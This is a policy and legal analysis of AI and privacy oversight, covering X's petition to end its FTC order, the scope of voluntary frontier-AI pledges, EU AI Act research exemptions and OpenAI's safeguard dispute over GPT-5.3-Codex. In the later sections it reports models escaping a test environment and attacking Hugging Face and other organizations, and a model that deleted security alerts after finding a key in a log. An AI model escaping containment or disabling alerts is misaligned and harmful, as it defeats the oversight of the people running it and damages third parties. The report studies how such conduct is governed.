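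The petition also relies on *Yeh v. Twitter*, a private lawsuit about the same use of phone numbers and e-mail addresses. In January 2026 a California appeals court held that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed the practice. X argues that this ruling removes the basis for the 2022 order, just as defects in the complaint against Rytr removed the basis for Rytr's order. But the FTC was not a party to *Yeh*, and the California Supreme Court has agreed to review the case. X says the review is limited to whether the plaintiffs were entitled to sue. The FTC can also treat a statement as deceptive even if a long privacy policy contains the truth, since someone adding a phone number for security may reasonably rely on the explanation next to the box where they enter it.

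X's complaint about free speech is more serious. In December 2022, FTC staff used the order to demand the names of journalists to whom Musk had given access to internal files. A partner at Ernst & Young, which had been the outside assessor, later testified that he felt the FTC was trying to influence the firm's findings in advance. If staff misused the order in these ways, the Commission could limit what they may demand or how they may deal with assessors without cancelling the ban on misleading users about privacy. The senators reply correctly that the order does not regulate what X may host or remove, but this does not address the complaint about how staff used their powers.

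### The same AI used as an argument on both sides

X Corp. begins its argument about AI with its connection to xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot. It says the order diverts engineers to paperwork, slows product development and creates uncertainty that discourages experiments. It cites the AI Action Plan and argues that the reasoning in Rytr applies "with even greater force" to its own order. It also warns that a future FTC could use the order to pressure the whole group of companies over their technology choices.

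The petition does not name an AI product that the order stopped or delayed. Many companies could say that engineers who fill in compliance forms might be building AI instead, so accepting this argument would release almost any technology company from almost any order. X would have a stronger case if it identified a useful feature its staff had abandoned because of the order and explained why a safer version was impractical. The available evidence suggests that the order has not hindered X's AI development, since Grok trains on American users' posts by default while the order is in force, according to Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026).

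Opponents cite Grok as a reason to keep the order. The three senators pointed out that the chatbot had generated sexualized images of women and children without consent. They wrote that a company in that position "deserves more scrutiny of its data and safety practices, not less." Other critics object to X using people's posts to train Grok, and argue that an AI developer with access to a large social network has more ways to misuse personal information than Twitter had in 2022. Check My Ads (2026), a group that monitors online advertising, told the FTC that X's current leadership presented a "serious risk" to privacy and security.

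The order's privacy duties apply to "Covered Information", which excludes anything a user intends to make public through the service. Most posts on X are public, so the order probably does little to restrict their use for training Grok. Both X and some opponents therefore seem to overstate how much the order limits AI training on users' data. The definition should still cover private messages, phone numbers and posts that users have restricted to approved followers. It probably also covers private conversations with Grok if X collects them.

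The scope clause creates another gap. It extends the privacy program to businesses that X controls, but the senators describe xAI as X's parent company, so xAI's own handling of data may fall outside the order unless other wording covers it. The order would still cover X's decision to give xAI access to private data, because the program applies to disclosing information as well as using it. As with Snap's order and My AI, the duties concern information about users and would do little about the images Grok makes.

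Grok strengthens the case for keeping the order as a protection against X sharing private information or misdescribing how it uses that information. Addressing harmful images and training on public posts would require different terms or another law. The FTC could seek those terms under section 5(b), but opponents of the petition have mainly asked the agency to reject it, and rejection alone would leave these gaps in place.

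The FTC said its commissioners would vote after the comment period ended on July 2, 2026. The Commission's 120 days to decide would have run out on September 12, but no ruling had been reported by early December. X remains under the order and says it will have to start paying for another assessment unless the order ends before 2027.

### Whether 20 years is too long

X's petition also tests the FTC's usual 20-year term for orders. MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reports that twelve states led by Iowa support X, while privacy groups oppose it. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), a group that favors limited government, supports the petition and criticizes the FTC's consent orders generally. Villafranco made his case for shorter orders in a comment on the petition, adding that the Commission has not seriously revisited its policy in decades.

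TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group that has opposed automatic 20-year terms since 2016, found merit in many of X's arguments. But it wanted the FTC to make general rules for consent orders before revising or cancelling this one, arguing that a consistent framework could survive changes in the agency's leadership. Making general rules first seems right for the 20-year term, because if the term is too long for everyone, X has no special claim to be released first. X wants general criticism of long orders to count in its favor, but it assures the FTC that releasing X "would not require the Commission to rethink Meta's."

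Twitter's history partly supports each side. A ten-year order from 2011 would have covered the entire period in which Twitter misused security information, but it would have expired in March 2021, while the FTC was still investigating. The government could probably still have sought penalties for recent violations, but it would have had no order to strengthen. A five-year order would have expired about three years before the misuse ended.

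The length of an order matters less if someone regularly checks whether it still makes sense. The Justice Department's three-year reviews of the AT&T decree were meant to provide that check. The FTC normally reviews an order only when the company petitions or the Commission chooses to act. Companies are likely to petition when an order is too burdensome, but not when a new product has made it too weak. Users can complain that an order is too weak, but rule 2.51 gives them no right to a decision.

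### Who decides after *Trump v. Slaughter*

On June 29, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) changed who ultimately controls these decisions. President Trump had removed Commissioner Slaughter in March 2025 because her service was "inconsistent" with his administration's priorities. The FTC Act allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a limit the Court had upheld in 1935. The Court now ruled 6–3 that this limit was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the FTC exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive".

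Section 5(b) still requires changed conditions or a public interest reason to reopen or cancel an order. But the commissioners who decide what the public interest requires now serve only as long as the president wants them. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), a law firm summary, predicts that the White House will have more direct influence over the agency's consumer-protection priorities and that policy will change more from one president to the next.

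The Rytr decision shows that the White House already had considerable influence over the FTC. Six months before the ruling, the FTC said the AI Action Plan "requires" it to review its orders. Only two of the five commissioners the law provides for were then in office, both Republicans, and the same two appear on X's petition. A commissioner could still vote to keep X's order, but the president could now lawfully remove that person for doing so.

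The ruling can also work against companies, because a president who distrusted AI developers could appoint commissioners willing to tighten their orders on the same public-interest ground. X warns that a future FTC might use the company's order as leverage, and the ruling makes that fear more reasonable. But if commissioners can also cancel an order because it conflicts with the current president's policy, users cannot rely on its protections lasting 20 years.

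This makes the dispute over Meta's order more important. *Slaughter* does not let the president remove federal judges. If Kelly decides that only his court can modify the order, a future administration that wanted to tighten it would have to convince a judge that circumstances had changed. Meta would also need a judge's approval for an early release, although *Rufo* and the AT&T case suggest that approval would be easier to get if the government agreed.

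X's settlement also combined a court order with an FTC order. In 2023 X unsuccessfully asked the federal court in California for relief before turning to the FTC. If that court followed the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, one could argue that the FTC, acting alone, could not release X. But neither X nor an FTC that wanted to release it would have reason to make that argument. The users an order protects generally cannot appeal if the FTC cancels it, although the company can appeal if the FTC tightens it.

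## Which AI models the voluntary pledges cover

Each AI company decides whether its new model falls under the voluntary safety pledges it has made. No court or agency settles the question, although one does decide what the orders against Meta, Snap and X require. Anyone who disagrees with a company's decision about a pledge can only point to the text and complain. In the 2023 White House pledge and the 2024 Seoul pledge, companies promised testing, security and public reports, but largely only for the most capable models. Coverage therefore depends heavily on how a company interprets "frontier" and "release".

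### Who signed, and whether the pledges still apply

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first pledges, which the White House published in July 2023 as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024.

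The companies said they intended to keep the White House commitments "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody undid the pledges.

Regulation may have started to replace the voluntary promises. California's SB 53 overlaps with the promises about testing and reporting, though it does not cover the promise to watermark AI-generated pictures and sound. The pledge does not specify whether a state or foreign law can replace the promises, whether they can lapse one at a time, or who decides. A company that wanted to drop one of them could plausibly argue that it had already expired.

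The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the Seoul pledge's sixteen original signatories. They included most of the large American developers, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu.ai, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reports that more had joined by February 2025.

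The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has no end date and allows the companies' approaches to "evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly. It set one deadline, for publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organization that tests AI models, covers frameworks from twelve companies, ten of them among the original sixteen. It includes none from the other six (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute), although some of them may have published something that METR did not count.

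### What counts as the frontier

Where the July 2023 commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives the example of models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and any other model then released. Commitments that don't mention particular models, such as the one to fund research on social risks, have no such limit.

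Most of the September signatories trailed the leading developers, so under that clause many of them would have promised very little about their own models. The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company". The Seoul text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

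These clauses give different results for the same model. The results in the table are inferred from the wording and assume that "current" and "most advanced" refer to the day the new model comes out.

| New model | White House, July 2023 | White House, September 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable model in the industry | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A company's best model so far, level with its strongest rival | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
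| A company's best model so far, well behind its rivals | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A cheaper model, weaker than the company's own flagship | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| A specialist model with exceptional ability in biology | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The last row matters because the promised tests partly concern biological weapons. The White House texts compare models "overall", and the Seoul text covers only general-purpose ones, so a narrow model could be the most dangerous one available and still fall outside all three texts. Within days of the July announcement, the think tank CNAS (2023) warned that the commitments seemed to leave out narrower systems, as well as any model no more capable than GPT-4.

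CNAS treated GPT-4 as a fixed standard. The phrase "currently released models" supports that reading, since the companies were writing in July 2023 and named the models they had in mind. On that reading, the pledge covers any new model that beats GPT-4, so its scope has grown much broader and now includes many small, cheap models that are not considered frontier models.

If the meaning of "current" instead changes as companies release better models, the pledge always covers the few most capable ones, which is probably closer to what the drafters wanted. But a model that would have needed thorough testing in January could fall outside the pledge by June because a rival had released something better, even though it could still help with a cyberattack just as much. The text fits both readings. A court would look for evidence of what the parties meant, as the appeals judges did with "integrated"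 in the Microsoft case, but no court is likely to hear a dispute about this pledge.

The September wording covers a new model only if it is more powerful than the most advanced one the company has "produced", whether or not that one was released. Read literally, it would exempt a model sold to the public from the promised testing if the company kept a stronger one for its own staff. Nobody seems to have intended this, and writing "released" instead of "produced" would have prevented it.

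Under all three clauses, a company must also know how capable a model is before it can tell whether it has promised to test it. This is less of a problem in practice because developers run some tests on every important model. However, a company's own early results can determine whether the public sees any later results.

### Disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model, so it was a frontier model. But Google labeled the release "experimental" and took about three weeks to publish a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. A Google executive said the company planned to publish the card when the model became generally available.

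In the White House text, the companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". An experimental version that members of the public can use is a public release in any ordinary sense. Google had a better argument about timing, because the text does not require companies to publish the report on the same day as the model.

In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google told *Time* magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers. The Seoul text requires companies to assess risks "before deploying" a model and does not use the word "release" in this context. It separately requires them to be open about how they assess risks, but sets no date for doing so. Google could therefore have met the first requirement by testing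 before March and the second by publishing in April.

The lawmakers' complaint was still persuasive as an argument about the pledge's purpose. A safety report is most useful to outsiders before millions of people start using the model, and a company that can postpone the report by calling a release experimental controls when scrutiny begins. But the drafters did not include a deadline, such as "no later than the first public access", that would have settled when the report was due.

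OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, its name for a model's safety report. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that none was coming because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". When OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT a month later, its head of safety systems said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3, a stronger OpenAI model, in intelligence.

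OpenAI had signed the July 2023 text, so whether it covers GPT-4.1 depends on what "current" means. If "current" refers to July 2023, the text would cover GPT-4.1, which was clearly more powerful than GPT-4, a model named in the scope clause. If it refers to the time of each new release, the text would not cover GPT-4.1, because OpenAI already had stronger models on the market. The Seoul definition is harder to apply because it does not specify whether a model has to match the leading models at everything or only at some things. GPT-4.1 was very good at writing software but weaker than the best models at difficult reasoning.

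OpenAI's position was reasonable as policy, because a second report on a weaker model may add little when the company has already published a full report on a stronger one. But this reasoning depends on the weaker model also being less risky. A model can be worse at mathematics but easier to trick into giving dangerous instructions, and a lower price lets more people use it. OpenAI could have published a short note with its reasons for the exemption and the main test results, which would have taken little work and let outsiders check whether the model was less risky.

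### Models used only inside the company

Both disputes concerned models that the public could use. A company can also use a model internally, for example to write software or run experiments, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. The White House pledge does little to cover this internal use, because its detailed promise of testing and its promise of reports both apply to "major public releases".

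The exception is the security pledge, in which the companies promised to guard "unreleased AI model weights" (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and to limit access to staff who need it. The drafters were thinking of thieves and disloyal employees who might copy a model, not of a model that breaks into somebody else's computers while staying on the company's own.

The Seoul text is much better at covering models before public release. It requires companies to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before and during training "as appropriate". Its strictest promise is that companies will not "develop or deploy" a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds. The text does not define "deploy", but a company that gives thousands of its engineers an AI agent has deployed it in the usual sense. Even if a company took "deploy" to mean public release,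 "develop" would still cover the model.

The weak point is again that outsiders cannot check whether a model counts as frontier AI if they do not know it exists. The text lets companies withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it is too commercially sensitive for the benefit to justify publication. It asks them to share such details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

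### The escaped agents and the EU's research exemption

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident" (quoted in Andrš 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

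The problem may have begun well before the escape. According to a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), OpenAI staff saw unusual communications during testing in May but let the training continue. A duty that starts at release would have taken effect too late to cover these events.

These incidents have raised the same question about binding law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks they pose. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. But the Act also exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers the two companies' tests.

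Article 2(6) exempts models that a company builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu argues that together these three provisions leave a structural gap, because most of developers' duties begin only when a model goes on the market.

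*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), written before the incidents, argues for a narrower reading of the exemption, in which Article 2(6) covers only models that a company trains and uses exclusively for scientific research. If employees also use the model for everyday work, research is no longer its sole purpose. On this view, using an AI system inside a company brings it under the Act just as selling it would. Andrš likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt just because it isn't released outside the company.

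That argument is stronger for a model that engineers use every day than for one still in testing, since Article 2(8) explicitly exempts testing. It also might not apply to work confined to offices in California, because the Act defines putting a system into service by its use in the EU.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it does not obviously apply to attacks on real companies by models that OpenAI had meant to keep contained. Extending the phrase to accidents might be good policy, but it would remove the exemption when a company most needed it.

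The Commission may find it easier to rely on the companies' duties as providers of models they already sell. Providers must assess risks that may stem from "development" as well as from use. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory seems stronger if the model that escaped was an early version of a product, or if released models took part in the attack. It is weaker if the escaped model was a separate research model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

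Bastians and Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require companies to report similar ones in future. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office and the public, so regulators learned of it without first having to settle whether the Act required OpenAI to report it.

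Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the inquiry public on October 14. The AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

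Accounts of the timing differ. Huxiu reports that Virkkunen confirmed a first round of requests on August 29, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others, while Stanciuc dates the requests about the breaches to October. More specific questions may have followed a general round.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to do so that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that it was "currently assessing the replies received" from the two companies. If it goes ahead, its ruling would be the first official decision on the exemption's scope, and a company could challenge it in the EU's courts.

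### Scoring companies against the White House pledge

A year after the first White House signing, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done to keep their voluntary pledges, and six replied. The magazine found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information and public reporting. Wang and colleagues later scored all sixteen signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

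The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company got one point for an indicator if its public documents showed it had done what its wording required, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Unclear wording was a main cause of the disagreements.

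The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. No company got a point for helping citizens understand AI. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered every kind of risk the pledge listed.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and the signatories have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The scores therefore measure only what companies have visibly done. This is a serious limit for the security of model weights, where the average score was lowest. The paper gives that average as 17% in the text and 23% in the table, entirely because Palantir's score changes from zero to full marks.

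The scorers had to interpret the pledge as a judge interprets a decree, but without evidence from negotiations. To decide whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team, they looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection passed. They were more generous with the promise to protect children. Meta got the point for working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scorers rewarded constructive steps and ignored contradictory ones because the text included no way to weigh the two.

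Wang and colleagues were stricter about sharing information. Meta had claimed that publishing details about its models was enough, but they required companies to share something beyond what they made public. They also gave Salesforce no credit for paying people who report security flaws, because the company did not specify that the program covered its AI systems. Both decisions seem fair, and they show that a company and an outside assessor can both read a commitment carefully and still disagree about whether the company has kept it.

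Scoring companies on promises that did not apply to them also made the scores harder to compare. The average for watermarking was 92%, largely because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks. Among the eight companies that do make such models, the average was 84%. The researchers acknowledge that the promise to protect model weights made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models, yet a company with no published security practices got zero for it. Because an inapplicable promise could raise a company's score in one category and lower it in another, small differences between companies mean very little.

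Wang and colleagues examined each company's flagship, the model that seemed most prominent or capable, and acknowledged that other models might also be in scope. If they had applied the July clause literally, most companies would have had no model to score, since only a few had built anything beyond the industry frontier. Choosing flagships made the companies easier to compare, but it largely accepts how the companies present their own products. A study that used the same rule in the spring of 2025 would probably have examined o3 and never looked for a safety report on GPT-4.1.

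## A company interpreting its own safety framework: OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's safety framework is much more detailed than the White House and Seoul pledges, but it has led to the same kind of dispute. On February 5, 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work on long tasks with little supervision. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a level at which its Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of omitting one of these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguard did not apply to the model.

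The safeguard was meant to protect against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, had taken effect five weeks earlier, so the state's attorney general could challenge OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

### The framework and the clarification

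OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its cybersecurity rules in a table whose columns define each level of capability, describe the harm it could lead to, and list the safeguards. A model reaches the High level if it can automate either whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws.

The harm column for High describes two dangers. One is that people will use the model to carry out more attacks, and the other is that the model itself will get around OpenAI's controls, such as the sandbox that isolates it from other computers. OpenAI mentioned autonomy only in describing the second. On the day of the release, it added a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that applied the autonomy condition to the safeguard.

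| Text | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Framework, harm column | April 2025 | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could weaken its ability to manage all other risks |
| Framework, safeguard column | April 2025 | OpenAI must have High-standard safeguards "against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment" |
| System card | February 2026 | The safeguards are "needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy" |

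Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI wrote in the note that it had "recently realized" the framework was ambiguous, and promised clearer wording in future versions.

The Midas Project based its complaint on the safeguard column, which it read as requiring the safeguards as soon as OpenAI used a model rated High widely inside the company. OpenAI read the two columns together and concluded that it needed the safeguards only if the model was also autonomous.

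### Which reading fits the document

The framework's wording supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI put the limits it set on some safeguards in the safeguard column, where protections against misuse are "for external deployment" and protections against misalignment are for "large-scale internal deployment". It could have added "of models with long-range autonomy" there. The definition of High doesn't mention autonomy either.

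OpenAI can reasonably answer that the safeguard column's heading calls the entries "risk-specific" and that the framework elsewhere requires safeguards that minimize "the associated risk". The misalignment safeguard clearly responds to the second danger, which the framework describes as arising when the model is autonomous. If the model can't act alone for long, the safeguard may have little risk to reduce.

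But the appendix that the safeguard refers to already covers a model without autonomy. It lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that it has controlled the risk from misalignment, and the first is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would support that claim with evaluations of long-range autonomy. The requirement therefore still applies to a model without autonomy, which can meet it easily. If the requirement applied only after OpenAI had found autonomy, the first claim would be of little use, because OpenAI would already know that it was false.

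Another table in the framework lists capabilities that OpenAI is still studying, including long-range autonomy. The "potential response" to long-range autonomy is a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High in a tracked area, such as biology or cybersecurity. If that response applies only to autonomous models, as its place in the table suggests, OpenAI's reading makes the cybersecurity rule largely repeat it. This overlap is weaker evidence than the appendix, because the response is tentative and would be a report rather than a safeguard.

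The purpose of the rule could support either reading. Safeguards take time and computing power, so OpenAI had reason to save them for models that could cause harm on their own. But a company can misjudge what its model can do, and that mistake is more dangerous when the model is good at hacking. The two readings differ mainly in what happens when OpenAI isn't sure whether a model is autonomous. The Midas Project's reading requires either evidence that the model lacks autonomy or some other adequate protection, while OpenAI's reading lets the company go ahead until it has evidence that the model is autonomous.

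At least one outside reader had interpreted the rule as the Midas Project did before the dispute began. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of reaching High in cybersecurity, but added "probably".

The Midas Project's reading is better, mostly because of the appendix, but OpenAI's is possible. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with him in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. Calling the documents unambiguous goes a little too far, since the framework does connect safeguards to risks and this particular risk to autonomy.

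### What OpenAI knew about the model's autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, the safeguards were unnecessary only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have evidence of such autonomy, but also that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for measuring it. It had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. A spokesperson said that the company's experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

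The substitute test is hard to interpret. Mowshowitz reports that the model scored 77.3% on version 2.0 of the benchmark, up from 64% for its predecessor. Without a threshold, a high and rising score doesn't show that a model lacks autonomy. The Midas Project also points out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The system card contains other evidence on both sides. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI saw this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model set off so many security alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, used it to get into the alert system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but the model kept trying similar tricks without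 success. The US government's AI testing center found that the model could still make progress on hard security problems after tens of hours of work.

On the other hand, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. OpenAI's simulated networks also had fewer defenses and distractions than real ones. A model could work for many hours and still not meet the framework's demanding definition of long-range autonomy.

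This evidence left the question open, and OpenAI handled its uncertainty about autonomy differently from its uncertainty about hacking. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but it treated the lack of clear evidence about autonomy as enough to avoid the safeguards. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have been equally cautious about both. He seems right, since the danger OpenAI described comes from the two abilities together, and the company was no more certain about one than the other.

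Good tests were hard to find across the industry. Transformer's *Going in blind* describes companies struggling that month to tell whether their models had dangerous abilities. This difficulty excuses OpenAI for lacking a definitive test, but it is also a reason to prefer a rule that does not require one.

For five months, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex, which gave some protection. But the monitoring checked the model's actions afterwards, so it could not stop harm in progress. OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards that the framework requires.

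The appendix also lets OpenAI rely on evidence that a model behaves well, and the monitoring suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was rarely misaligned. Apollo Research, an outside tester, found low rates of covert deception, though it also found that the model was unusually good at sabotage when told to attempt it. OpenAI could have argued that this evidence met the requirement. It would then have had to document and defend its case, which was the purpose of the safeguard.

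### What SB 53 adds

Before 2026, the dispute would have been mainly about OpenAI's reputation. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their frameworks must cover risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

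Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because a company could choose its own plan and change it when necessary.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well a company follows its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, but this exception does not cover the duty to follow the framework. If OpenAI sincerely misread its own rule, its public statements might be protected, but it could still have broken the law by leaving out the safeguard.

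The attorney general enforces SB 53 by suing for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Late changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Those audits would have started only in 2030, too late to settle this complaint.

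A penalty of that size is unlikely to change a major release. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not delay the model by a single day to avoid a fine in the millions. He also noted that, awkwardly, the law got OpenAI in trouble for making a good commitment and being honest about not meeting it. A company with a vaguer framework would have had less to violate.

The complaint assumes that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow the Preparedness Framework in February. OpenAI did not dispute this in its reported reply. If the law instead required OpenAI to follow a different document, leaving out the safeguard would not by itself have violated the duty to comply, though the rule on misleading statements could still have applied.

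### Clarification or amendment

Within OpenAI, it makes little practical difference whether the note interpreted the framework or amended it, because the chief executive, or someone he designates, both makes the final decisions on safeguards and approves changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on both, and the board can reverse a decision.

If the note materially changed the rule, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework with a justification within 30 days, by March 7. The note was a paragraph near the end of a system card, which is hard to describe as a modified framework. If it only explained what the rule had always meant, the safeguard was never required and OpenAI had nothing to publish.

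The note looks more like an amendment. It added a condition to a safeguard that had none, and did so the first time OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had also had time to fix the wording. In November 2025, it wrote in its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it expected models to cross this threshold "in the near future". The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release.

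OpenAI might have had a good reason for calling the note a clarification. SB 53 lets a company amend its framework without announcing the change in advance. But an amendment on February 5 would not have excused an earlier breach, and this safeguard was for internal use, which began before the public release. OpenAI's engineers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug its training and manage its deployment. If that use was already large enough to trigger the rule, OpenAI could show that it had complied all along only by interpreting the rule, not by amending it.

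Drafts or e-mails from April 2025 could settle what OpenAI originally meant. In the Internet Explorer case, the appeals judges could look at a phrase that the parties had deleted during negotiations. OpenAI didn't negotiate its safety framework with another party, so the drafting history is held within the company. The attorney general could obtain it through an investigation, but outside critics can't.

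A court would also have to decide whether to resolve any remaining ambiguity in OpenAI's favor. Courts do this for companies that the government accuses of contempt. That rule has less justification here, because OpenAI alone wrote the text and could have made it clearer. In contract cases, courts often interpret unclear wording against the party that drafted it. Always resolving ambiguity in the developer's favor would reward vague frameworks, although a court might still hesitate to penalize a company for breaking a rule that reasonable people read differently.

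### California's response and a second framework

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI safety laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex had been reported by early December, so the disputed rule still has no official interpretation.

On May 28, OpenAI published a separate document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that it is the company's framework under SB 53. It repeats the old definition of High cybersecurity capability almost word for word, as the second of three tiers, but replaces the disputed safeguard with a general promise to apply "appropriate" measures and keep risks at acceptable levels.

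The new document deals with autonomy in a section on losing control of a model. The section's tiers describe how well a model can work alone and avoid detection, but OpenAI calls most of them "exploratory" and does not tie each one to a specific safeguard. The document covers internal use only "in some cases", when a model might get around oversight.

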